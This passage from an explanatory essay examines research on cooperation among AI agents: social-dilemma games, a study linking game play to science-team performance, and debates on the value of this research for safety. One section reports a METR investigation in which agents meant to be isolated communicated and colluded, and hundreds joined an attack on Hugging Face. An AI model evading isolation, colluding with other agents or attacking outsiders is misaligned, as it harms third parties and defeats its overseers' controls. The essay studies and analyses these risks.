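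Guidance also helped centrally trained agents, including those in four-player Hanabi, even though cycles aren't supposed to hinder them. At least part of the benefit must therefore have another source. A simpler explanation, which Liu and colleagues suggest for the navigation game, is that an agent with a steady goal is easier to predict, which would give the other agents a more stable problem to learn from. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by making one agent predictable without changing the relevance graph.

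### Why it doesn't settle conflicts of interest

All the agents in these experiments share the main task reward, and Liu and colleagues require that the secondary goal not conflict with it. Their method therefore selects among outcomes that are equally good for the main task. This can prevent miscoordination, such as that between the language models trained on different driving rules, but it does not address conflicts of interest.

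The same bonus of 3 has a very different effect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. If one player receives it for cooperating, that player gets 6 rather than 5 when the other cooperates and 3 rather than 1 when the other defects, so it always cooperates. The other player then defects, because defecting gets it 5 and cooperating only 3. Apart from the bonus, the guided player gets 0, less than the 1 it would have got without guidance.

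In a repeated game, a designer could instead guide one agent towards tit-for-tat, which gives a co-player that adapts a reason to cooperate. Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Such guidance would not resolve the bargaining problems that Stastny and colleagues studied, where one deal gives the two agents 4 and 1 and the other gives them 2 each. Guidance could lead both agents to the same deal, but whoever controlled it would decide which agent did better.

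## Whether results hold for deployed agents

Liu and colleagues built every agent in their Hanabi teams and trained them together. A company that deploys language-model agents often has less control, because it may use a model that another company trained and its agents may have to interact with unfamiliar agents.

For a result from a small game to hold for deployed agents, they have to behave like the agents in the study, and their work has to resemble the game in the ways that affected the result. Either condition can fail. Changing the learning algorithm reversed the long-run outcome of the apple game, and Claude Fable 5 looked selfless in one version of Malenfant's warning game and unwilling to help in another. Researchers can directly test whether results carry over by measuring the same models in games and at work, then checking whether their behavior in the games predicts their behavior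 at work.

### Six games and a science project

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran a test of this kind on 41 open-weight models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Copies of each model played six games, by default in two groups of five.

- In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10. Its payoff is twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus its own effort.
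- In the common-pool game, each player can take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The game triples what is left and shares it equally. Taking a token gains a player 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and costs the other nine 2.7 in total.
- A second version of the common-pool game lets players pay to fine members of their own group.
- The collective-risk game is a version of the one described earlier, with a target of 100 tokens over ten rounds and a 50% risk of losing all savings.
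- In the public goods game, players can keep their tokens, put them in a pool that doubles them for their own group, or put them in a pool that multiplies them by 1.5 for everyone.
- In the O-ring game, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, players withdraw units from a shared pool to improve their own work. Each unit costs the player 1. A group's output depends on the product of its members' quality, so one careless member can ruin it. If both groups produce enough, everyone gets 20.

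The same models then worked on a simulated science project. Four teams of two or three agents prepared a dataset, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The datasets were artificial, so the researchers knew the right answers. Agents could run code, pass files on and ask another team to redo its work, and all of them shared one budget. Another language model rated the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

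Kumar and colleagues estimated how each game score related to the ratings, holding constant the other game scores, the model's size, its results on three standard ability tests, and the project's conditions. For each behaviour, the table shows the estimated difference in a report's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model one standard deviation above average on that behaviour.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
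|---|---|---|---|
| More effort (weakest link) | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More taken (common pool) | −0.065 | +0.651 | unclear |
| More taken (common pool with fines) | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More contributed (collective risk) | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More given to the group (public goods) | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| More withdrawn (O-ring) | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

### How strong is the prediction?

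Kumar and colleagues conclude that game behaviour "robustly" predicts performance at work, though they claim only an association. Their full statistical model explains 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. The model also includes ability, task and other conditions, so these figures don't show how much the games add.

The table gives little evidence that more cooperative models do better work. Four of the games have a clearly more cooperative behaviour: making more effort, giving more, and taking less in both versions of the common pool. These games give twelve links between cooperation and the ratings. More cooperative play went with better reports in four and worse reports in seven, and one was unclear.

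The individual effects are also hard to interpret. The effects on accuracy are small. Two of the effects on quality are implausibly large and have opposite signs, probably because the two common-pool games measure nearly the same thing. When two measures overlap, a regression can give them large opposite effects that mostly cancel out. A model one standard deviation above average on both games would be only about 0.13 higher on quality.

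The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and conditions but only 41 models, and each model's game scores are the same in all of its projects. The published formula has no separate term for other differences between models, so it treats repeated projects by one model as if they were independent evidence about the games. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the paper reports.

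The most consistent result is from the O-ring game, where models that withdrew more did worse on all three ratings. The paper calls these models greedy in some places and disengaged in others, but neither description fits the rules, because each unit a player withdraws improves its work and is subtracted from its own payoff. If everyone withdraws 5, each group produces 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ = 23, below the required 50. If everyone withdraws 6, each group produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ = 54, and each player ends up with 20 − 6 = 14. If everyone withdraws 10, they also succeed but each ends up with only 10, so a model that withdraws too much wastes its own payoff as well as the pool.

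The O-ring score may partly measure whether a model can work out the right amount. Several small models chose high numbers almost regardless of the game. They put in nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, took nearly the maximum from the common pool, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective-risk game, where 1 per player was enough. They look selfish in the common-pool game and generous in the other two, but a tendency to choose high numbers could explain all three results.

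Even if the games mainly measured competence, they could help developers choose a model. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about 20 runs of each game give reliable scores, and that the runs together take about as long as three science projects. A developer with one project in mind might do better to run that project three times. However, a developer could reuse game scores for other projects, provided the link between scores and project results holds there too.

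### Where the link failed

In a more direct test from the same study, Kumar and colleagues prompted some agents to use theory of mind, which means thinking about what others believe and want. In the games, this moved play 0.035 closer to the group's best outcome, on a scale where that outcome is 0 and the selfish equilibrium is 1. In the science projects, the same kind of prompt had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality and raised completeness by only 0.023. It also made no significant difference to how work passed between teams.

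Comparing the same models with and without the prompt is better evidence than comparing different models, because the models' ability stays the same. The prompt improved cooperation in the games but had almost no effect in the work tasks. The improvement in the games was small, though, so a larger one might still carry over. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the models could apply theory of mind in a simple game but not while handling a complex task.

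The project also lacked the main feature of a social dilemma, because no agent had a payoff of its own to protect. All the agents on a project were copies of the same model. The shared budget was meant to create some tension, but its size, from $0.50 to $10, had no detectable effect on any rating, probably because even the smallest budget was usually enough. Based on the paper's token counts and prices, the average project cost less than $0.50 for 39 of the 41 models. Some individual projects may have come close to the limit, but the results are weak evidence of whether agents would hold back when a resource runs short.

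Experiments that use copies of one model also don't show how an agent would respond to partners that behave differently. In a further test with their collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues placed each of their five models with scripted partners. In one condition the partners always contributed nothing, so the group could not reach its target. In the other they always contributed the maximum, so the group would reach the target anyway. A player does best in both conditions by contributing nothing, but none of the models did so, and two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled.

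A stronger test would use mixed teams and a budget that runs out, and would vary how much an agent gives up by helping in both the game and the job. If the same models became less helpful in both when they had to give up about the same amount, that would be good evidence of a link. The test would also need to include the strongest commercial models, which Kumar and colleagues left out, partly so that the models judging the reports would not rate their own work.

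### Agents that cooperated when they were meant to be isolated

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a case of cooperation outside a game. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, not working for customers. The figures are approximate because METR, which evaluates AI systems, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records.

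This was collusion in the first section's sense, because the agents cooperated at an outsider's expense. A game could have addressed the first of the six questions, whether such behaviour can arise at all. In it, researchers could have given many copies of a model a common goal, a forbidden communication channel, and an outsider they could harm.

Researchers could have used the same game to help answer the second and third questions. They could have varied the number of agents or made their goals conflict to see when collusion appeared. To study the mechanism, they could have fixed the other agents' behaviour, as Malenfant did, and checked whether an agent joined because it expected to benefit or simply because others had joined.

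Most of the games in earlier sections don't include anyone outside the group of cooperating agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI used in the evaluation, succeeded in all of Malenfant's games in which two agents could pay to warn each other. Nobody outside the pair could be harmed in those games, so the results don't show whether Sol would refuse to help a partner if doing so harmed someone else.

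A graph could have addressed the fourth question, about interventions. If agents are isolated, the graph has no arrows from one agent's messages to another's decisions. An analyst could have added those arrows and worked out what the agents would gain by cooperating if the isolation failed, which might have shown that a safeguard depended entirely on keeping them apart. But the graph could not have shown that the isolation would fail, and an analyst who trusted the isolation would have had little reason to add the arrows.

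Neither method could have answered the fifth question in advance, because the answer depended on the particular models, tasks and software. The sixth question asks for a proof that these agents would never collude. Such a proof would probably have assumed that they could not communicate, which turned out to be false.

### What does the research contribute to safety?

As the first section described, Dafoe and colleagues and Hammond and colleagues argue for studying how AI systems treat one another. In 2020, Jesse Clifton added a research agenda on how powerful AI systems might end up in harmful conflict, for example through threats or failed bargaining. If these researchers are right, studying small games is a way to look for problems with few resources before such systems are in wide use.

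In the comments on *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), the researcher Paul Christiano questioned how much separate work cooperation among AI agents requires. He pointed out that people who can get AI systems to do what they want could use them in existing firms and governments, and that the systems could also represent people in markets and democracies. He asked which of the remaining risks technical research could reduce. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, replied that studying learning agents in social dilemmas might reveal a harmful pattern that a specific regulation could prevent.

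Andrew Critch, who wrote the post, answered that making everyone's assistant more powerful doesn't automatically make society healthier. He argued that AI systems also need to be transparent and visibly fair, because otherwise they add to political instability and competitive pressure. The example of assistants that book every table in town supports part of each argument. As Critch's view implies, making the assistants more obedient would not solve the problem. But restaurants could solve it by charging a deposit, an ordinary measure that requires no research on multi-agent learning.

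Another objection is that the research may cause harm. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika warned in 2022 that the skills agents need to cooperate also help them collude, and that improving these skills may make AI systems more capable in general. Dafoe and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection, warning that cooperative abilities could be used to exclude and coerce others. One reply is that researchers can study how to detect or break up cooperation, as in the experiments where separating trained sellers lowered prices. They can also test existing models without training better cooperators, but developers can then use those tests as training targets. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their results could help developers train models to be as collaborative as possible, but more collaborative agents are not necessarily safer if they can also turn against an outsider.

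### Critch's ratings

In his post, Critch rated ten areas of AI research by how much they help with existential safety, which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. He called the scores entirely subjective. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and 6 for educational value. He rated its neglect at 5 for 2015 and 4 for 2020, and predicted 0 for 2030.

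He scored the research low on helpfulness mainly because he thought companies would most likely use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might themselves endanger people. He saw the most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because this could prevent destructive conflicts. But he warned that even this work could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people, who might gradually lose influence. He considered the research educational because it shows how hard it is to get a group of agents to behave well.

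Critch gave only 1 to preference learning, which studies how a single system can learn what one person wants, so the score of 2 doesn't mean that he preferred that kind of research. He gave 7 to computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's wishes into a group decision. He did not rate graphical models separately. The closest area on his list is agent foundations, which includes decision theory and game theory, and he gave it 3 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value.

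Christiano wrote that he would have ranked the areas differently, though he said he had not thought about it deeply. He and Critch disagreed in part about research that makes AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and this disagreement also bears on multi-agent research. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough. If the standard is 99%, better research lets them release a system sooner, but the system is still 99% reliable. Christiano thought that companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so better research would also make the released systems more reliable. If Critch is right, research on cooperation mainly makes interacting agents arrive sooner, while if Christiano is right, it also makes them less likely to fight. The ratings don't provide evidence for either assumption.

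### An older question about multi-agent learning

Researchers were arguing about the purpose of this work before they became concerned with advanced AI. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) wrote that the field was pursuing several distinct aims and should separate them. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2007 with replies.

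In the pricing experiments, whether Q-learning is a good method depends on the aim. If most pairs of Q-learners fail to reach an equilibrium, Q-learning is a poor way to compute one. It may still be a good way to predict what real pricing programs will do, if those programs learn in a similar way. Someone designing a better pricing program would need a different test, such as how much the program earns against unfamiliar rivals.

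The replies accepted different parts of the argument. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist’s perspective on multi-agent learning*, agreed that some of the paper's categories matter for economics but said others do not. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe. The science project illustrates Stone's point because its agents had no separate payoffs, and so no conflict of interest for game theory to analyse. They still had to divide the work, share their findings and finish the report.
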